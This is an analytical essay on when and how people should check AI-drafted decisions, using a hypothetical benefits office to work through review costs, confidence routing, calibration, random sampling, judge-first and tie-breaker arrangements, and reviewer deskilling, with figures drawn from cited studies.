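As before, *e* is the share of wrong drafts, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false correction rate. Let *k* be the cost of one check and *L* the loss from one wrong final result. A draft that goes out unchecked causes an expected loss of *eL*. A checked draft costs *k*, and it still ends up wrong if the caseworker misses an error, with probability *e*(1 − *c*), or introduces one, with probability (1 − *e*)*f*. Checking therefore pays if

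*k* + *L* × (*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*) < *eL*,

which simplifies to

*L* × (*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*) > *k*.

The expression in brackets is the expected number of errors one check removes, minus the number it adds. For the office, it is 0.04 × 0.6 − 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0144. Over 10,000 drafts, caseworkers correct 240 errors and add 96, so full review leaves 256 errors instead of 400. The review costs 40,000 euros, or about 278 euros for each error avoided. If a wrong decision does less than 278 euros of harm on average, checking every draft costs the office more than it saves.

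*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives the same condition in another form. Review pays if *q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that the output is right and *r* is the probability that it is wrong after review. If *q* is 96% and *r* is 2.56%, the break-even loss is again 278 euros.

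Checking can do harm even when *k* is zero. It reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 1.6% in the office. If the developer improved the system until only 1% of drafts were wrong, the same caseworkers would correct 60 errors and add 99, raising the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 139.

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. E. Deming proposed an error rate above which factories should inspect everything and below which they should inspect nothing, as Baudin (2017) recounts. Deming rejected acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a few items from each delivery, because some customers would still get defective products. If inspection finds every defect and spoils nothing, the rule above becomes *e* > *k*/*L*, so for a given error rate it is best to inspect everything or nothing. Papadakis, who tested Deming's criterion on manufacturing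 cases, points out that it assumes the factory monitors its process continuously and makes no batches while the process is out of control. An office that doesn't track its error rate cannot use the criterion to decide between checking everything and checking nothing.

Checks can also vary in depth. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reviewed another model's drafts. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error led to 10 hours of lost time. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600 minutes) were defective. But one lookup already caught 32% of the defective drafts, and at an error rate of 5% it saved about four minutes per draft compared with either checking everything or checking nothing. These percentages may not carry over to human reviewers, but a caseworker who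 compares only the income figure with the payslip may still get much of the benefit of a full check in a fraction of the time. How long a check takes depends on the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can save time even under full review if checking is much faster than producing the output, as with copying fields from a form, but not if a check takes nearly as long as deciding the case.

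The loss per error is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and it can vary. Under the law described in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, American states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of their food benefit costs from October 2027. A few more corrections could therefore save a state just above that threshold hundreds of millions of dollars, but would bring no such saving to a state at 4%. An underpaid household loses the same amount in either state.

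### Routing by confidence

Many systems give each output a confidence score, which an operator can use to decide what people check. The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who worked on machines that recognise printed characters and gave separate weights to errors, correct recognitions and *rejections*, where the machine declines to answer. Under what was later called Chow's rule, a system with this *reject option* declines whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how heavily declining is weighted relative to an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is weighted a fifth as heavily as an error. The system then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between.

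Suppose the office ranks its drafts by confidence, and the least certain 20% contain 70% of the errors. Caseworkers check these 2,000 drafts, which contain 280 errors. They correct 168, miss 112 and introduce errors into about 17 correct drafts. The other 8,000 drafts go out unchecked with 120 errors.

| Drafts checked | Wrong final results | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 euros |
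| Random 20% | 371 | 8,000 euros |
| Least certain 20% | 249 | 8,000 euros |
| All | 256 | 40,000 euros |

Routing leaves slightly fewer errors than full review, at a fifth of the cost. Only 1.5% of the confident drafts are wrong, just below the 1.6% at which review starts to correct more errors than it adds, so having caseworkers check those drafts too would correct 72 errors and add 79. The comparison assumes that caseworkers perform equally well on the confident drafts and the rest, but a draft that is difficult for the system may also be difficult for them.

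Whether a score concentrates errors this well has to be tested. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates for language models, the least certain half of the answers contained 83% of the errors. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a medical image system whose score flagged 10.6% of cases. The system was wrong in nine in ten of these, but they contained only half of all its errors. The share of flagged cases that were wrong could be this high only because the system was often wrong. In the office, by contrast, only 280 of the 2,000 flagged drafts (14%) contain an error, so caseworkers would find most of them correct.

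Outputs can also be routed to reviewers by flags or risk scores instead of by confidence. The SNAP simulation compares the language model's flags with a statistical model that ranks cases by risk. A flag gives reviewers a specific item to check, but an undisclosed job leaves no discrepancy to flag. The risk model can still rank such a household highly, though it doesn't show reviewers where to look. Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% line, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone 25, and both together 26. In the median jurisdiction where both methods succeeded, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as the combination. Much of this advantage comes from assuming that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes twice as long as checking a flag and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 80%. Flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below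 the line, depending on which errors the simulation treated as detectable.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule accounts for the system's chance of being wrong but not the person's. In *learning to defer*, developers model both and hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018), who wanted to make joint decisions by people and machines more accurate and fairer, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who treated prediction and handover as a single problem. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later extensions to several experts. In the benefits office, such a system might send a barely legible handwritten letter to a caseworker, who can read it easily, but keep a complicated calculation that the software does better.

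Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases, whatever the reviewer's average over all cases. In their example, a system predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, and a reviewer needed an accuracy of about 93% to improve on it. They also built a risk estimator from six kinds of signal and compared it with Chow's rule, which applies a threshold to the system's raw confidence. The estimator was better at ranking errors, but it cost 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule (one unit is the price of a review), in part because it sent 44% of days to a reviewer instead of 31%. When they repeated the comparison with 12 prediction models, the estimator beat raw confidence on six. A more elaborate routing method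 is therefore not necessarily worth adopting, and a simple threshold is a reasonable starting point.

These rules usually treat the burden of a review as fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a queue, so a case sent to an expert may have to wait, and the wait adds to the burden. If caseworkers can check 2,000 drafts a month and the routing rule selects 3,000, families will wait longer for money they are entitled to. The office can hire staff or review fewer drafts, but either way it should include the delay in its calculation.

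### Why confidence scores need calibration

The office can select the least certain 20% of drafts with any score that ranks wrong drafts low, but it needs *calibrated* probabilities to apply the cost rule to individual drafts. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the drafts scored at 95% are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

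One common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts outputs into *M* groups by score and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in group *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose the office's 8,000 confident drafts have an average score of 99%, but 98.5% are correct, and the other 2,000 have an average score of 95%, but only 86% are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.2 percentage points. The scores greatly understate the risk in the drafts that most need a check, even though the overall error looks small. Developers can often correct such scores by comparing them with known answers and fitting a curve that converts each score into a realistic probability. They have to correct the score for the whole decision because, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial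 Document Recognition* notes, high confidence in each character doesn't mean that the software has assigned an amount to the right side of an account.

Language models often give poor estimates of their own reliability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often systems answered legal cases wrongly while rating their own confidence at 9 or more out of 10. This happened in 6.7% of cases for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a lawyer would have missed all of these errors.

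The way an operator extracts the score also matters. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic under eight set-ups with similar accuracy. A hypothetical rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the rule flagged 36.0%, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. In the set-up where it flagged 0.9%, the remaining outputs were barely more accurate than the full set. The model in that set-up wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the procedure may have read a probability from before the final answer. An operator could make the same mistake without noticing, because the only visible sign would be a short review queue.

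Even good scores can fail on unfamiliar cases, where a system may be confident for no good reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity* rejection from *novelty* rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity rejection applies where more than one answer is plausible, and novelty rejection where the system had little or no similar training data. Yu and colleagues therefore added a test for cases unlike the training data. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the test flagged every case, so it detected that the conditions were unfamiliar but could not pick out the cases most in need of review. Sending every case to a reviewer gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if review was assumed to be perfect and unlimited.

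### Random samples of the unchecked outputs

Under routing, no caseworker sees the 120 errors among the office's confident drafts. The records would even look reassuring, because every error caseworkers find is in a draft the system had marked as uncertain. An office that checks only the drafts routed to caseworkers therefore cannot discover that its routing is bad. Similarly, in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the true answer becomes known only for cases that go to an expert.

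A random sample solves this problem. If the office picks 400 of the 8,000 confident drafts each month and has someone decide each claim afresh, it can expect to find six errors. That would suggest about 120 errors in all 8,000 drafts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45 to 260. After a year at the same rate, the office would have found 72 errors in 4,800 drafts, and the interval would narrow to about 95 to 150 a month. The examination has to be more thorough than a routine check, which would miss 40% of the errors and make the system look better than it is. At an assumed 20 euros per draft, the sample costs another 8,000 euros a month. Routing and sampling together cost 16,000 euros a month, well under half the price of full review.

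Even if a sample contains no errors, some of the unchecked drafts may be wrong. If a share *r* of drafts is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in *n* independent drafts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drafts are wrong, the office would need to check 299 drafts and find no errors. For fewer than 0.1%, it would need about 2,995, according to a worked example in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. If many of the sampled claims come from the same employer and use the same form, they are not independent, and the office needs a larger sample.

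A person still needs to check the sample even when several runs agree. For 191 of Yorke's questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic, and the human coders had chosen a different one. Some of those human labels may be debatable, but a rule that sends a person only the outputs on which runs disagree would miss all 191.

Public administrations already combine routing with random checks. American states draw a random sample of SNAP cases each month, and auditors re-interview the households and collect new information, so they can find errors that leave no trace in the file. In Germany, officials must check by hand the tax cases that an automated system identifies as risky, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a state audit office, adds that officials should generally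 check only the points the system raises. But tax law also requires that enough cases be randomly selected for full examination, and in those cases officials must look beyond the system's points. The risk model itself may be faulty. In Bavaria, the state's supreme audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, found the model that sorts income tax returns into risk classes so defective that it questioned whether the state should keep it.

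### What the calculation leaves out

The cost rule assigns the same loss to every error, but errors differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a family 2,000 euros in debt and late rent, while a wrong grant costs the office 100 euros because it recovers most of the money. A caseworker who checks a refusal may prevent a loss of 2,000 euros, and she causes a loss of only 100 if she overturns a correct one. With the same catch rate and false correction rate, a refusal is worth checking if it has more than a 0.4% chance of being wrong. For a grant, the losses are reversed, and a check is worthwhile only above 30%. Yu and colleagues find a similar gap between thresholds for their river. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the water is safe is worth checking above a 1% risk of error, and a prediction of dangerous heat only above 33%.

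Some losses have no sensible price. A family the office has wrongly left without income may lose its home before an appeal succeeds, and a later payment won't get the home back. In an expected-loss calculation, many small savings can outweigh such a case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another even if the first always fails on a critical component. The paper therefore proposes a separate maximum rate for each kind of critical error. The operator minimises cost only among routing rules that meet these limits, and does not automate if none do. For the office, this could mean that a caseworker checks every draft that would end a household's only income, however confident the system is.

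Errors can also repeat. When one caseworker misreads a rule, the mistake affects her own claims, but the system can apply the same misreading across the district in a day. CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives this as a reason to involve people at all in *Using an AI system in production* (2022), so that certain errors do not become systematic. Suppose that 90 of the 120 confident errors come from a single misread rule about students' earnings. The cost rule counts them as 90 separate losses, ignoring that they all fall on students and that one correction to the system would end them. The monthly sample of 400 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of these errors. If whoever finds it traces the cause, that check can prevent 90 errors a month, but the formula counts only one.

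People also have a claim to a decision that someone can explain and reconsider, which a lower error rate does not satisfy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to know why, to point out what the office overlooked, and to deal with a person who can change the outcome. Yorke argues that public bodies need to justify their use of AI-produced evidence, and that the people affected should be able to challenge the justification. She also notes that having a human make the final decision does not settle whether there was good reason to rely on the system's output. A caseworker who signs a refusal she can't explain has not met the claimant's demand either. The office could meet it without checking every draft if a caseworker explained and reconsidered any decision on request, but this helps only those who ask. People who are ill, do not speak the language well or distrust the authorities may accept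 a wrong refusal, which is a further reason to check refusals more often than grants.

### When the system does better alone

The argument against routine checks starts from the same rule. Where the system is already more accurate than its reviewers, their corrections may do more harm than good, and the money would help more elsewhere. The physicians' trial by Goh and colleagues and the meta-analyses by Vaccaro's team support this argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, concluding that simply combining people and AI often gives worse results than the stronger of the two alone. With the improved system, full review would raise the office's errors from 100 to 139 a month. That means 39 more people would get a wrong decision so that the office could say a human approved it, and supporters of human review have to explain what those people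 get in return.

They can reply that an average does not determine who should decide a particular case. In the original example, caseworkers working alone get 6% of claims wrong and the system only 4%. But the system gets 14% wrong among the least certain fifth of drafts, and routing them to a person cuts this to about 6.5%, so the person clearly helps there. Margondai and colleagues would also keep people involved, but shift their work towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the system. They caution that the larger body of evidence comes mostly from simple systems that preceded today's language models. The catch rate and the false correction rate can also change. If better working conditions brought the false correction rate down from 1% to 0.2%, review would reduce errors whenever more than about 0.3% of drafts were wrong, and the improved system's 100 errors would fall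 to about 60.

A low error rate also does not last by itself. The system may change without notice or receive a new kind of claim, and an office that has stopped checking will be slow to notice the errors. This risk justifies checking random samples and giving people the power to halt the system, but it hardly justifies requiring a signature on every draft. The case for dropping individual checks is strong when the office can easily reverse the decision, careful samples keep showing that review adds errors, and the law does not require a person to decide. The case is weak for a refusal that could make a family lose its home, because even a 1% chance of error there is more than twice the level needed to justify a check.

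## Arranging a review so that errors are caught

If the office requires a caseworker to check the system's draft, it must also decide what she sees first. She can read the draft and then accept or change it, or she can decide the claim herself before reading the draft. Or she and the system can decide separately, with a second caseworker settling the claims on which they disagree. Each arrangement lets different errors through, and none of them helps much if the caseworker has no time to open the file.

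### The draft first or the person first

The quickest arrangement uses the AI as an adviser. It drafts a decision, and the caseworker reads the draft alongside the file, then signs or changes it. Because the draft directs her attention, she compares the stated income with the payslip but may not ask whether anyone else lives in the household. If this arrangement is failing, her corrections will mostly concern dates, sums and wording, while appeals will succeed because of facts that were already in the file.

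If the reviewer judges first, she records a provisional decision before seeing the AI's draft. She then compares the two and, where they differ, gives a reason for the answer she chooses. This lets her examine the evidence without the draft's influence, and any differences show her where to look again. But she has also done most of the work of deciding the claim, so the draft saves little time.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American physicians. They worked on the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used, with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. The group that could consult the model from the start averaged 85%. The other group first answered using ordinary reference works, then gave the model the case and their answers, and revised. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. The true difference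 between the groups' final scores could plausibly range from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points against it. The group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The model's advice also did some harm. Among the physicians who judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model but fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial mainly measures how well physicians used good advice and provides less evidence of how well they rejected bad advice.

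The physician's answers also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's output 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. GPT-4 is an old model, but an operator can avoid the problem with any model. The office's system should produce its draft before the caseworker enters anything, and the software should hide the draft until she has answered.

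Other results on whether people should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer are mixed. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI support had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without it, and the AI rarely turned a correct first answer into a wrong one. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians must have rejected or overlooked many correct suggestions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians formed their first hypothesis but did little afterwards. Judging first may protect people from bad advice partly because it makes them less open to any advice.

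Accuracy isn't the only reason to judge first. Participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, who were shown imagined medical consultations, said without prompting that they preferred the physician to form an assessment before seeing the AI's. Claimants might feel the same about a refusal. But judging first becomes a formality if caseworkers enter a provisional decision within seconds just to make the draft appear. If their final decisions never differ from their provisional ones, they are ignoring the drafts and the office gains nothing from the system.

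### Two independent judgements and a tie-breaker

When a person and an AI system judge a case separately, their agreement settles it. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority wins. The accuracy of this arrangement is easy to calculate for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a claimant is entitled, if all three judgements are independent and both people are equally accurate. Let *p* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the system is right. The result is correct in three situations:

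- the first person and the system are both right: *p* × *a*
- the first person is right, the system is wrong and the second person is right: *p* × (1 − *a*) × *p*
- the first person is wrong, the system is right and the second person is right: (1 − *p*) × *a* × *p*

Accuracy is therefore

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*.

For a person who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time, this gives 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, or 92.8%. They disagree in *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = 26% of cases, which then need a second person. The combination beats the system alone if (*p*/(1 − *p*))² is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). That holds here, since 16 is greater than 9, but if the system were right more than about 94% of the time, people with 80% accuracy would make the results worse.

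Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with using AI as an adviser. They used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. For each case, they took the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI, and worked out what the tie-breaking rule would have decided. The rule was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Nobody worked under this arrangement, so the study cannot show whether people take less care when they know that a colleague may settle the case.

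The gain comes from cases in which the AI was right and the first person wrong:

| Situation | Correct result with AI as adviser | Correct result with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who received the AI's answer as advice tended to keep their own view, whether or not the AI was right. When a second person broke the tie without knowing there was a disagreement, that person sided with a correct AI far more often. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer in 47% of cases, whereas people who received the same answer as advice rejected it in 80%. The tie-breaking arrangement is therefore worse at stopping the AI's errors, though it is more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

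The 80% is higher than the rate in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, where radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. But the 80% counts only cases in which the person's own answer was right, and in at least two of the datasets people had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

The table also shows that the judgements were not independent, because the second person would otherwise have been right equally often in both situations. Cases that mislead the system are apparently difficult for people too. With the rates from the table, the worked example gives 0.72 + 0.08 × 0.47 + 0.18 × 0.71, or 88.5%, which is below the system's 90% on its own. Using the AI as an adviser would give 84.5%. These are rough illustrations, since the rates come from other tasks, but an operator that relies on the simple formula will overestimate the accuracy of the final result.

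In the benefits office, caseworkers alone get 6% of claims wrong and the system gets 4% wrong. If their errors were independent, the arrangement would leave about 81 wrong decisions in 10,000, compared with 256 under full review of the drafts. Caseworkers would decide every claim from scratch, at the 20 euros assumed earlier for a fresh decision, and a second caseworker would decide 952 of them again. This would cost about 219,000 euros a month instead of 40,000, or roughly 1,000 euros for each further error avoided. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a missing document can mislead the system and the first caseworker in the same way, in which case they agree on the wrong answer and nobody looks again.

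An operator can also treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Suppose the office refuses a claim only if the caseworker and the system both reject it. Under the same assumption of independence, only 0.24% of entitled claimants would be wrongly refused, but almost 10% of those not entitled would receive the benefit. EU law applies a similar idea to certain biometric identifications, which two people must separately confirm before anyone acts on them. The breast-screening study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* allowed the AI to prompt further examination of a woman but not to cancel one. Two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior readers examined the marked regions.

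Results depend on who the second person is. When one of the most accurate people broke the tie, results were 17 points better than with AI advice if the first judge was weak, and 5.6 points better if the first judge was strong. When one of the least accurate people broke the tie, results were between 1 and 3.3 points worse than with advice. The office should therefore give disputed claims to its most accurate caseworkers, who need to see only a small share of all claims.

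Based on the office's figures, the caseworker and the system should disagree on about 9.5% of claims. If that suddenly drops to 3%, the system may have improved, but caseworkers may also have found a way to look at the draft first. When the caseworker and the system make the same error, the claim never reaches the second caseworker, so the office can find these errors only by checking a sample of agreed claims.

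### Warnings and explanations

An operator that keeps the AI as an adviser can try to make reviewers more alert to its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose as before. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The display used the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

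The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and because the physicians received both parts together, the trial doesn't show which part helped. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gives them three further opinions on the recommendation, so much of the benefit may depend on how well those three models recognise errors. If all three share ChatGPT's mistake, the light is green for a wrong recommendation, which encourages the physician to be less careful. In the benefits office, this would show up as errors concentrated among the green drafts, which caseworkers approve faster than the rest.

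The more familiar remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning to a single diagnosis. Compared with no AI, the step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5 points and the ranked list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

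When the AI's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases if it headed a list, and in about 25% to 31% if it came in either of the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop considering anything else. A benefits system that lists five possible grounds for a decision could likewise lead a caseworker to overlook a sixth that is the right one.

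The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Each format produced between four and seven wrong diagnoses, too few to establish whether the reasoning helps physicians recognise errors.

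Other research gives little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. Berger and colleagues made 16 comparisons between explained advice and a tie-breaker, and the tie-breaker was more accurate in 11. Explained advice was more accurate in three, all from a task where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People working alone did barely better than chance on that task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may justify an answer that it reached in some other way.

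An explanation is most useful if the caseworker can check it against something else. "The claimant earned 1,900 euros in March, according to the payslip on page 14" directs her to the evidence, whereas a fluent paragraph on why the income is too high may only make the refusal sound better. If explanations raise approval of wrong drafts as much as approval of correct ones, they are persuading caseworkers without helping them find errors. Notes that repeat the system's wording and mention nothing from the file are a simpler sign of this problem.

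### Time, evidence and freedom to disagree

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could look for the system's typical weaknesses or make sure that borderline cases received a fair grade. Some also liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is unlikely to catch many errors. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many wrong grades people caught, but they show that when reviewers don't have enough time for the task, they choose for themselves what to check, and the operator doesn't know what they left out.

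At a staff cost of 30 euros an hour, the 4 euros that the office spends on a check pay for eight minutes. Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to read the draft and six to compare its main statements with the documents. If a backlog leads managers to allow only four minutes, she can still read and sign every draft on time, but she can no longer trace most statements to their source, so she will miss the letter that does not exist. The failure is hard to see in the office's statistics because the number of signed decisions stays the same. Managers can see it in the times between opening and signing a draft, and in documents that nobody opened. They also need to look at whole days, because a reasonable average can hide a rush before closing time.

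Access to the original evidence matters for the same reason, as it probably did for the hotline staff in Allegheny County. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. The office can make checking easier by linking each statement in a draft to its source page, provided that caseworkers can also search the rest of the file. Links help caseworkers catch invented facts but not omissions, because a child left out of the draft has no sentence to link. Caseworkers who check only the linked pages will find fewer omissions than before.

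Reviewers also have to be alert and willing to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues take up an account of effective oversight that requires both, along with knowledge and the power to intervene. The operator influences willingness through what it rewards. If a caseworker can approve a draft with one click but has to fill in a two-page form and speak to her manager to change it, the office discourages disagreement. Pay can discourage it too, as it may have done in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. It is safer to ask for a short reason whether the caseworker approves the draft or changes it, and to leave override rates out of staff appraisals. Setting a target for overrides would not help, since caseworkers could meet it by changing correct drafts.

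Pressure can also come from outside. Keller (2026) reports in *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research* that a federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers to resist clients who insist that they use generative AI for legal research. A lawyer whose client will pay only for quick research has little freedom to take longer over it. A minister who has promised decisions within three days would put similar pressure on the office. People who do not feel free to disagree tend to voice their doubts privately and leave them out of the record, so an operator may learn more by asking caseworkers in confidence which drafts they regret signing than by counting overrides. Participants in the workshops also wanted to exchange views with other reviewers, which would help caseworkers notice when several of them had seen the same odd mistake.

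### How reviewers lose skill and keep it

All these arrangements rely on people who could decide the case themselves. Training seems to help people resist wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainees in breast imaging, found that those with more training were much less prone to automation bias, although the sample was too small to estimate the difference reliably. If regular use of AI erodes this ability, a review that works at first may fail years later, even if the procedure hasn't changed.

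There is little direct evidence of such a loss, and the main example is still the study of Polish endoscopists that Sánchez reports. Berger and colleagues cite less direct evidence. People who rely on satellite navigation learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, and some early studies in education found that students learned less when they relied heavily on AI. But other studies found benefits when people used AI intermittently or first attempted a solution themselves. These findings suggest that it matters how much people use AI and at what point, and they give some support to judging first even where that saves no time.

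Lawyers are discussing the problem for beginners, who may never acquire the skill. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), a law firm's article, describes *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case in New York federal court. The defendant won, but on 24 September 2026 Judge Arun Subramanian ordered its lead counsel to state whether anyone had used AI to prepare a brief, and whether unchecked use explained certain quotations and a citation. In his order of 29 September, he imposed no sanctions but called the episode a "wakeup call". He told lead counsel who use AI to confirm that every citation, quotation and legal proposition has been double-checked. He also cautioned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs merely to save money, and warned that relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development. Among other remedies, he suggested that lawyers write a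 first draft without AI.

The passage on training identifies a weakness in the usual promise that a lawyer will check the result, because a beginner who has never built an argument may not notice what is missing from a polished one. The passage is advice, and the order creates no general rule that first drafts must be free of AI. The passage is also not evidence that young lawyers have become less able. Duane Morris would allow AI in some first drafts. The firm proposes more human effort at the start of work that teaches lawyers to identify issues and choose authorities, and less on routine work that someone can check mechanically.

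The obvious remedy is regular unaided work with feedback. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators and the more recent research on learning both support this, but no trial has yet shown how much practice reviewers of AI outputs need. The office could use its monthly sample of 400 confident drafts for this practice. If 25 caseworkers share the sample and decide the claims without seeing the drafts, each gets 16 unaided claims a month at no extra cost. They can then compare their decisions with the drafts to get feedback. Most of these claims will be easy because the system was confident about them, so the office should add some difficult ones. Newcomers probably need more practice, for example a first few hundred claims of every common type before they see any drafts.

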